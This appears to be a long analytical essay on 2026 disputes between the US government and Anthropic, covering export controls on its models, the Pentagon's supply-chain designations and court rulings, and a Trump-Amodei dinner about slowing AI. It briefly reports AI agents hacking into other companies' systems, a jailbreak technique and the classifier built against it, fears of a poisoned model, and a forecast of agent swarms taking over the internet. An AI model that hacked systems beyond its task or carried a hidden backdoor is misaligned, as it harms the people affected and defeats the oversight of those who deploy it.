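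On 19 June Trump went further in an interview with Axios. Asked whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security, he said, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He had found Amodei "nice" and "smart" at the summit. He also said Amodei had responded "very quickly" and "very responsibly", which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account that Amodei refused to act.

The controls were still in force when Trump said this, and the models stayed restricted for at least another week. His change of mind therefore probably owed more to meeting Amodei than to any technical result. Pressure on Anthropic continued. When the interviewer raised the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use in February, Trump said, "I have the power to use a lot of things," but added that he might not have to.

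Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, did much of the detailed work with the government. He spoke several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, over the weekend after the order. Later he could go through the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists. Some commentators thought he had replaced Amodei as the company's negotiator, but a source told Axios that Amodei never stepped aside.

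Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Weak safeguards were supposedly the reason for the order, but according to Anthropic, the government's own researchers at CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

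Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number on the list at more than 100. Foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model, according to the letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when its foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

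Lutnick addressed the final letter to Brown. It recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing present and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane pointed out that the letter set no criteria for reinstating the requirement and offered no hearing or appeal.

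Anthropic went further in its own announcement, promising to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right.

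Bove called the settlement "a reset of sorts". Anthropic and the government were working together more closely in July than in April. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors now knew that the government could take the company's best products off the market within hours.

### Control without published rules

In both episodes, officials relied on private conversations and letters to control who could use a model. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at Kessler's hearing that the administration increasingly made policy this way instead of writing rules that apply equally to everyone.

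Such a system favours companies that can reach the right people. Jassy, whose company both funds Anthropic and competes with it, got his concern to the Treasury secretary in a day. Legion LegalTech, which said the shutdown threatened its existence, had to go to court. Anthropic benefited as well, because its co-founder could talk to a cabinet secretary over a weekend and its chief executive had a seat at the G7, access that a small developer receiving the same letter would not have had. Anthropic had also been open with the government about what Mythos could do, and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that other laboratories might now be less willing to discuss their models' weaknesses.

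Many people suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic in particular. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against the company or extreme caution about national security, but called it "simply cartoonish" either way. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising its product as dangerous. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," he wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

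OpenAI's treatment is evidence against the idea that officials were simply protecting their friends. Altman was on far better terms with Trump than Amodei was, yet OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was on hold in early July while the company held daily technical talks with the government. OpenAI then released it only to approved customers, at the government's request. Officials seem to have been applying the rule they had described in June, that any model at the level of Mythos had to go through them. They were still gentler with OpenAI in one respect, because they intervened before customers had come to depend on the model.

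Defenders of the June order can argue that the government had no slower procedure available. Writing a public rule takes months, and Fable was already in use around the world. Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that Commerce might have only one-off private directives unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules. An official who believed on 12 June that Fable was dangerous, and had failed to persuade Amodei, had few other options.

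This is a fair defence of the individual officials, but the administration had chosen to have no other procedure. It scrapped a Biden-era rule on exporting model weights in May 2025, and Sacks made sure that the June executive order avoided mandatory licensing. If Anthropic's source is right, the government also knew about Fable's launch in advance and could have raised its concerns then.

Even if the order was urgent, Commerce could have issued it just as quickly and then given Anthropic written reasons, a review date and the conditions for lifting it. Six days after the order, members of Congress were still asking for the reasons and the conditions.

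Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He and Lutnick agreed that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, and Amodei wanted Congress to set out in law how it could do so.

Kessler told the July hearing that he expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". For the time being, he pointed companies to the voluntary scheme in the June executive order, and said they now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. Spencer Fane concluded that the scheme had become compulsory in practice.

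## The Pentagon blacklisting in law, and what became of it

The White House and Anthropic both reportedly wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the April talks, leaving it to the courts. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, each with its own definition of such a risk and its own process for court challenges. By late November 2026, Anthropic had defeated one designation, but the other still kept Claude out of Pentagon work.

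### What the two laws cover

Congress passed section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code in 2010 because it worried that a global computer industry gave enemies a way to tamper with military equipment. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in her August judgment that Pentagon instructions from 2012 listed "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements" as the likely culprits.

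Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Its definition, like section 3252's, begins with sabotage and malicious functions, but it covers acts by "any person", and its catch-all is "otherwise manipulate" rather than "otherwise subvert". A supplier that openly restricts its product is not obviously subverting anything, but it is less clear whether it is manipulating the product, and the case in Washington depended on that question.

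| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before an exclusion | The defence secretary consults officials, finds in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tells Congress which measures he considered | The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond, unless the secretary claims urgency; he must also consider less intrusive measures |
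| What the Pentagon can exclude | The supplier's products in national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and military command | The supplier's products in the Pentagon's information systems, whether the department or a contractor puts them there |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court, with an appeal to the appeals court for that region | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

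Section 3252 gives the supplier no hearing in advance. Lin presumed that Congress was thinking of hostile foreigners, who generally have no constitutional right to such a hearing. The law also limits court review, but Lawfare argued that this limit might cover only decisions about what the government discloses, and could not protect actions the law never authorised.

Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), as *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained on the day Anthropic filed. The company therefore had to sue over the section 4713 designation in Washington and over the other designation in San Francisco.

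### A contractor with two kinds of work

An engineering firm might use Claude both to write software for a military command system and to plan delivery routes for a supermarket chain. Hegseth's post of 27 February would have made such a firm choose between Claude and its Pentagon work. Neither law authorizes the government to force that choice. The government conceded in court that this part of Hegseth's order had no statutory basis, although its lawyers had earlier refused to agree to an injunction against it.

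Under section 3252, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of the command system. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) explains that the Pentagon could tell contractors to exclude a supplier, or withhold its consent to a subcontract. It would have no authority over the supermarket's delivery routes. The regulations also exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a Pentagon contract, so the firm could probably keep using Claude to draft its staff newsletter.

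The section 4713 designation has much the same effect on this firm. It blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk. The firm can still use Claude for a supermarket chain, which is not a defence customer. The designation is still in force, so real contractors are in roughly this position today.

In practice the two projects are harder to separate, because the firm's programmers may have used Claude to write code that both share. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on what to do if their products already contained work produced with Claude. After the D.C. Circuit ruled in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious firm might therefore stop using them,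 even though Hegseth had no power to order it to do so.

### The first rulings

Lin's injunction of 26 March relied heavily on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to punish people for what they say. The Pentagon had held Anthropic's statements to the press against the company in its papers. Lin said that punishing a company for drawing public attention to a contract dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She blocked Trump's ban on agencies using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company, and the section 3252 designation.

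The ruling left the Pentagon free to change suppliers (Lin, 2026). The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled on section 4713.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao weighed the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, without yet deciding whether the designation was lawful. They considered the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In their view, a suspension would harm the government by having judges manage the military's choice of AI supplier during a conflict.

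Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called this a "resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. But the judges had also granted Anthropic's request for a quick hearing. They could more easily defend describing the harm as contained because Lin had already blocked the wider measures, which Anthropic said could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

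Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, sounded doubtful about Anthropic's case at the 19 May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Katsas said that even setting aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the fear of a remote kill switch, the Pentagon would still have a concern because the model is unpredictable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) pointed out that AI models in general are unpredictable, so this alone could not explain why the Pentagon had singled out Anthropic.

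The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, answered that the main problem with Anthropic was trust. She said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", meaning that Anthropic, which had insisted on two limits, might later insist on a third.

Anthropic had far more outside supporters in the case than the Pentagon did. They included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. The docket lists only one outside brief for the government, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

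### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The White House visit did not soften the Pentagon's position. On 19 March the department had sent Anthropic its supporting documents for the section 4713 designation, and Anthropic had responded. On 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit again, and the court combined the two cases.

Meanwhile the Pentagon relied more on Anthropic's competitors. It had already signed up Google's Gemini, then OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, for GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. On 1 May it announced agreements with seven AI companies.

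These agreements probably do not protect Anthropic's two red lines. In January, Hegseth instructed that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. Under such a clause, a promise not to carry out illegal surveillance adds nothing, because the law already forbids it. Amodei had worried mostly about legal surveillance, which a supplier agrees to allow by accepting the clause.

The position on weapons is similar. The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, but it wrote the policy itself and can change it. If a future defence secretary loosens the policy, a supplier whose contract defers to it has no veto.

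A company could still try to enforce its limits by technical means, with a model that refuses certain requests or a filter that blocks them. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on some kind of "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in his leaked post. He was a competitor writing in anger, and a working filter could protect people better than a purely contractual promise like Anthropic's. But it is unclear what OpenAI's safety layer would stop, and a filter that blocked lawful requests would conflict with the Pentagon's main demand.

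The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If it has the same intention for the other models, the difference between the contracts may not matter much for now. Still, the department spent months resisting a clause that would have made the intention binding. Some employees of rivals OpenAI and Google evidently shared Anthropic's concerns, since they filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity.

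In the first week of March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered departments to remove Anthropic's products, including Claude, from all their systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts.

In June a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in military targeting and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International attributes the strike to the United States and says it killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been involved, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines. The disputed restrictions were thus narrow, since Anthropic had accepted that its model might help people choose targets.

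In September the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". It had also removed them from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software. It is unclear whether the statement covered the NSA's use of Mythos. The removal weakened Anthropic's position with the rest of the department. In February, officials had faced losing a model they depended on, but by autumn they had already done the work of replacing it.

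### Lin's August judgment

Lin issued her final judgment on 27 August, after the Pentagon had handed over the documents behind its decision. She found little in them, because Emil Michael's four-page memorandum contained all of the government's reasoning and the government had since dropped its most alarming claim.

The claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael repeated it in a sworn declaration on 17 March, but left it out of another declaration a week later. By then Anthropic had explained how the system worked, and the government did not dispute the explanation. Once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot access, alter or switch off that copy. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

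The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could try the same thing. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models, so only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart. She did not think that asking awkward questions or being stubborn about a contract made a supplier an adversary of the United States.

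Anthropic's free-speech claim depended on the government's motive. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government could then respond that it would have done the same without them. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's refusal to allow "all lawful uses" fully explained its actions. Lin disagreed, partly because the same restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a security clearance. The government's lawyers had also told her that the Pentagon feared secret tampering regardless of its contractual rights. She reasoned that, if so, signing would not have protected Anthropic.

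This last argument is weaker than Lin thought. At the meeting of 24 February, Hegseth had offered not to designate Anthropic if it accepted his terms, so agreeing at that point would probably have prevented the designation. The posts by Trump and Hegseth were stronger evidence for her conclusion, because they attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric and went far beyond replacing a supplier.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps that section 3252 and its regulations require:

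- The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
- Hegseth wrote that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the documents discussed any.
- His letters to six congressional committees were identical and left out the required explanation of the alternatives.

Michael dated his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, which suggested to Lin that officials were justifying a decision already made. She also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by not telling the company about the accusations in advance, which would have let it correct the mistake about remote access.

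Lin cited the 17 April meeting and the work on Mythos as evidence against the Pentagon, a sign that the government did not really fear Anthropic. Wiles and Bessent may have wanted to keep the Pentagon's dispute separate, but it was about whether the government could trust Anthropic, and their meeting was directly relevant to that.

Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. But she rejected Anthropic's broader claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

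Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that the words "national security" should not end a court's review. He objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a vital AI system keeps control over some lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to stop buying from the supplier, which Lin allowed the Pentagon to do. The Pentagon had argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not protect it if Anthropic came in as another company's subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that existing rules already seemed to deal with it.

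### The September ruling

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that having Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Katsas read the definition broadly, whereas Anthropic had argued that the law was meant for hostile states and other bad actors. He took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither word requires a bad motive on this reading, and he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On his reading, a company that shapes its model so that the Pentagon cannot use it for some lawful purpose is manipulating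 the product and denying a function, even if it does so openly and "with noble intentions".

Anthropic pointed out that it had no kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military that wants up-to-date AI has to keep accepting new models from the same supplier. He also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

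The wording of the law gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list, the introduction of unwanted functions, and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". A commander whose system stops working is also in the same trouble whatever the supplier's motives. But the reply about new versions is weaker than it sounds, because the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it. Testing would give it a chance to find new restrictions before it depended on that version, though it might miss some.

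Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, argued in dissent that the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word follows others such as "sabotage", which suggested to her that Congress meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, and she found the same purpose in the legislative history. She thought Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

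She also worried that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If OpenAI, Google or another company with a Pentagon agreement later objected to a lawful use, the Pentagon could threaten it with a law that, on the majority's reading, does not require any sign of disloyalty.

CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It thought the court had turned a protection against foreign spying into a way of coercing suppliers. Software companies routinely restrict how customers may use their products, so the majority's definition could cover many of them. The secretary must still find a national security risk and consider less intrusive measures, but the majority did not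 apply the second requirement strictly. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's procedural complaints. It reasoned that even if Hegseth had been wrong to claim urgency, an earlier hearing would have made no difference, because the company had since seen the evidence, responded to it and lost. It also held that the Constitution allowed a hearing after the exclusion because of the need to act quickly. Anthropic had questioned that urgency, pointing out that the Pentagon expected it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Even if the Pentagon needed that time to replace a system it no longer trusted, it probably had time to ask Anthropic for its side first if Claude was safe enough to keep running.

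### Why both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. The two courts did not contradict each other on this point, because a law about any person who manipulates a product can cover a company that a law about adversaries who subvert systems does not.

Neither court had authority over the other, and only the Supreme Court is above both. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, so the D.C. Circuit could not overturn her judgment. Lin could not review the section 4713 designation because Congress had given challenges under that section to the D.C. Circuit alone.

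They did disagree about free speech, where they applied the same constitutional rule to much the same events. Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's campaign for AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Hegseth's ultimatum fits this explanation, as does the fact that Amodei had argued for regulation for years without the Pentagon calling his company a security risk.

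But Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for different speech, its public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, which Michael's memorandum lists among its reasons. A finding that the Pentagon did not care about Anthropic's views on regulation does little to answer her point. The courts were also judging measures of different scope. A refused contract term could plausibly explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it is a poor explanation for ordering every federal agency, including those with no military role, to stop using the company's products.

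The combined result was better for Anthropic than the September headlines suggested. Lin's judgment protected its business with civilian agencies and with contractors' other customers, but Section 4713 alone was enough to keep Claude out of military work.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, about two weeks after Amodei dined with Trump, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A panel of three judges decides most appeals, but a majority of the court's eleven active judges can vote to have the full court rehear one.

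In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought they probably would. He counted three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The full court is also less friendly to Trump than the panel was, since it has almost twice as many Democratic as Republican appointees, according to Lawfare.

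Two recent decisions support his prediction. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit grants en banc review, maintains district court injunction* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the full court took up a dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and threw out the panel's opinion. According to the D.C. Circuit's *In re* (2026), a majority of the judges voted in June to rehear another case involving Trump. Henderson's dissent may also help, because it lets Democratic appointees side with a Republican one on the meaning of a statute.

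Anthropic can also cite an August ruling by the D.C. Circuit, which Lin relied on. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies, and the court held that Hesai should have had notice and a chance to respond first. It would be odd if an American supplier had less right to a hearing than a firm accused of working for China's military. The two decisions are compatible only if the Pentagon needed to act against Anthropic immediately.

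However, full rehearings have been rare. Law360's *En Banc DC Circ. Eyes Court Power Over FEC* described one as the court's first since 2021. Judges who might disagree with Katsas about the word "manipulate" may still hesitate to tell the military which software to trust, and even Henderson took part in the April order that left the designation in place. Some may also prefer to leave such a prominent dispute to the Supreme Court. The recent decisions make Morse's prediction reasonable, but they concerned other parts of the government, where the claim of military necessity was weaker or absent.

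Winning a rehearing would not immediately lift the designation. The full court could throw out the September opinion, but the designation predates that opinion and would stay in force unless the judges suspended or overturned it. Even if Anthropic eventually won, the Pentagon could still buy from another company. The victory would mainly matter to other AI companies negotiating with Hegseth and to contractors, who could use Claude on defence projects again unless the Pentagon found another lawful way to stop them.

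The full court had not decided on the petition by 20 November.

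## Trump's dinner with Amodei and the dispute over slowing AI

On Sunday 27 September 2026, two days after the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, Trump had Amodei to dinner at the White House. It was their first one-on-one meeting, though they had met at an energy and AI summit in 2025 and at the G7 in June. By then they had a new disagreement, unrelated to the Pentagon, because Amodei wanted the whole industry to develop AI more slowly and Trump did not.

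### The invitation

Amodei met Trump's chief of staff and Treasury secretary in April, and Trump told reporters he had no idea about the meeting. In September, Trump personally invited Amodei to the White House, according to a source quoted by Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei to have White House dinner with Trump*. The previous week, Amodei had missed a state dinner because of a scheduling conflict. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and other technology executives had joined Trump there.

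Anthropic had been talking about a one-on-one meeting for months. Some people advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump, a senior official told Axios. The meeting was worth the risk for the company because Trump could withdraw his February order or tell Hegseth to drop the designation, whereas Wiles and Bessent could only get Anthropic a hearing in April.

The White House had its own reasons to include Amodei. Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, were due to host the heads of the main AI companies that Tuesday, and a source said the White House wanted "everyone seated at the table", as Curi (2026) reported in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*. Anthropic was one of the few companies with the most advanced models and was preparing to go public, so it would have been hard to hold a convincing meeting about AI without it.

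### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei had published his argument on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always sought a middle way between refusing to build AI, which would leave it to authoritarian governments, and building it recklessly. He had hoped that companies would compete to be safe. But he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and he no longer thought that spending more on safety was enough. He argued that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

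He proposed slowing AI development without stopping it, and expected progress to "still seem fast" under his plan. He warned that without a slowdown, an AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents (AI programs that act by themselves) that could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026).

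It is too early to judge that forecast, but Amodei had some recent evidence for the general worry. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their own agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Both companies spend heavily on safety and had strong commercial reasons to avoid such failures.

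The best part of Amodei's argument is about competition. A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to companies that don't, and its caution does little to reduce the danger if a rival builds the same thing a few months later. Every company might therefore prefer that the whole industry slow down, yet continue at its current pace. Altman and Elon Musk, who compete with Amodei, both responded favourably to his proposal.

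### Trump's case against it

Trump had already dismissed the idea several times on social media, once mentioning Amodei by name. A few hours before the dinner, at a golf tournament near Chicago, he told reporters he planned to raise the subject. "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win,'" he said (Constantin, 2026, *Let's go and let's win*).

Above all, he wanted to win a race with China, in which he said there would be no "second place". Officials thought the American lead was short, and Bessent had put it at three to six months in April. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, China might soon have the most capable models, and the United States would then have little say over how anyone made them safe. Amodei accepts part of this argument, since he gives much the same reason for building AI at all.

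Delay also has a downside even if China never catches up. Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he wrote in the same essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, delay will mean that some people die of diseases that faster progress would have cured. Money was also at stake, because investment in data centres was lifting economic growth and the stock market.

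Trump made the case less carefully, saying on the Tuesday after the dinner, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." But a country that leads by a lot can slow down a little and stay ahead, so the argument about China is stronger if the lead is small. He also said he would not destroy anything over made-up threats, and compared the warnings about AI to warnings about global warming, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Приватна вечеря пішла на користь* (2026). That does not answer Amodei's point about the hacking incidents, which had already happened.

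China might also agree to slow down, which would remove much of the difficulty. The American and Chinese governments had agreed the week before to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, but Trump did not want to go much further. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, since America was ahead.

### Whether the companies needed the government

David Sacks objected for a different reason, asking why AI companies needed Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). He argued that Amodei could start with his own company if he thought the pace was dangerous.

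A company can hold back on its own, at least for a while. Anthropic did so with Mythos in April. The day after the dinner, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

But Amodei was asking for more than restraint by one company, which cannot make its rivals slow down. Competitors that agree to slow down together also risk breaking antitrust law. A legal requirement would solve both problems. Sacks's question is more useful for testing whether Amodei meant what he wrote than for arguing against a common rule.

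Other critics thought a rule would benefit Anthropic too much. The columnist Tiana Lowe Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic could not withstand more competition in the AI industry unless its revenue kept growing at an extraordinary rate. Rules that are expensive to follow can keep new companies out.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shared the suspicion but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. But he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, and called a race between unrestrained companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He complained that Amodei had too much power, and doubted that the industry should regulate itself.

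Anthropic's motives matter less if an independent body sets the pace of AI development, since that body could reject the parts of a proposal that only help Anthropic. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, the public has to trust the companies, and many people evidently did not. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken the week before the dinner, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Republicans faced midterm elections on 3 November, so Trump had a political reason to appear to be acting on AI safety, even though he opposed a slowdown.

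### The briefing against Amodei

Before the dinner, Amodei's opponents sent the White House a briefing about him, intended for Trump. Curi, who reviewed it for Axios, reported that it accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties". It imitated the style of Trump's posts, adding "WRONG!" after Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs as soon as this year.

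They called the quarrel with the Pentagon a "clear example of Dario showing he doesn't trust President Trump". This was an odd description, since the Pentagon was the one that had complained about trust. But the briefing presented a dispute about contract terms as a question of personal loyalty, which Trump was more likely to care about.

A few days earlier, Trump's allies had circulated talking points to the White House about Amodei's role in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. The talking points focused on the movement's oddities.

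Nobody has publicly established who wrote the briefing. It was not an internal White House document, so it is poor evidence that Trump's staff opposed the dinner, but it suggests that Anthropic's opponents could still get material to the president. A source familiar with the White House thought the briefing would probably reach him, though it is unclear whether he read it.

The briefing also shows that the opponents were worried the dinner could jeopardize the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its systems. The Pentagon had just won in court and could continue the removal, but Trump could reverse the decision himself, so it made sense for them to try to influence his opinion of Amodei. A friendly dinner would have posed little threat if the dispute had really been separate from Anthropic's other dealings with the government, as both sides reportedly wanted in April.

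### What came of the dinner

The dinner was set for 10 p.m., after Trump flew back from his trip. Little is known about the conversation. Trump later said he very much liked Amodei and his wife, which suggests she was there too. He called Amodei very smart and a bit different from what he had expected, according to InternetUA's summary of the Bloomberg report.

This was warmer than anything Trump had said in April. The table compares the two meetings.

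| | 17 April | 27 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who met | Amodei, Wiles and Bessent, and possibly others | Trump and Amodei, and apparently Amodei's wife |
| How it came about | Wiles took up a dispute that officials were complaining about | Trump invited Amodei, according to one source |
| Main subject, as far as is known | Mythos | Trump said beforehand that they would discuss slowing AI |
| Comments afterwards | Both sides issued statements calling the meeting productive | Trump praised Amodei, and Amodei spoke of working with the president |
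| Agreement | None announced | None announced, but both men signed a voluntary accord two days later |

At a White House lunch for about two dozen executives and industry leaders on Tuesday 29 September, Amodei said that if the companies worked with Trump and with each other, they could succeed and still keep AI safe. The Wall Street Journal reported this, according to *化敌为友 特朗普称赞Anthropic CEO“很出色”* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Trump praised Amodei again at the lunch, but he praised everyone else too, and called Jensen Huang of Nvidia handsome.

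Neither man had changed his mind about regulation. Trump promised the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Amodei told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

They did both sign the accord that came out of the lunch, along with Pichai, Huang, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Each company promised to set up strong internal controls on its AI, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. The companies also said they would try to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

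Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it had no penalties. He talked about appointing a board of about ten people to watch over the industry and an official to oversee the agreement, but named nobody that day. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. Some of the companies were already doing some of what the accord covered, or had promised to.

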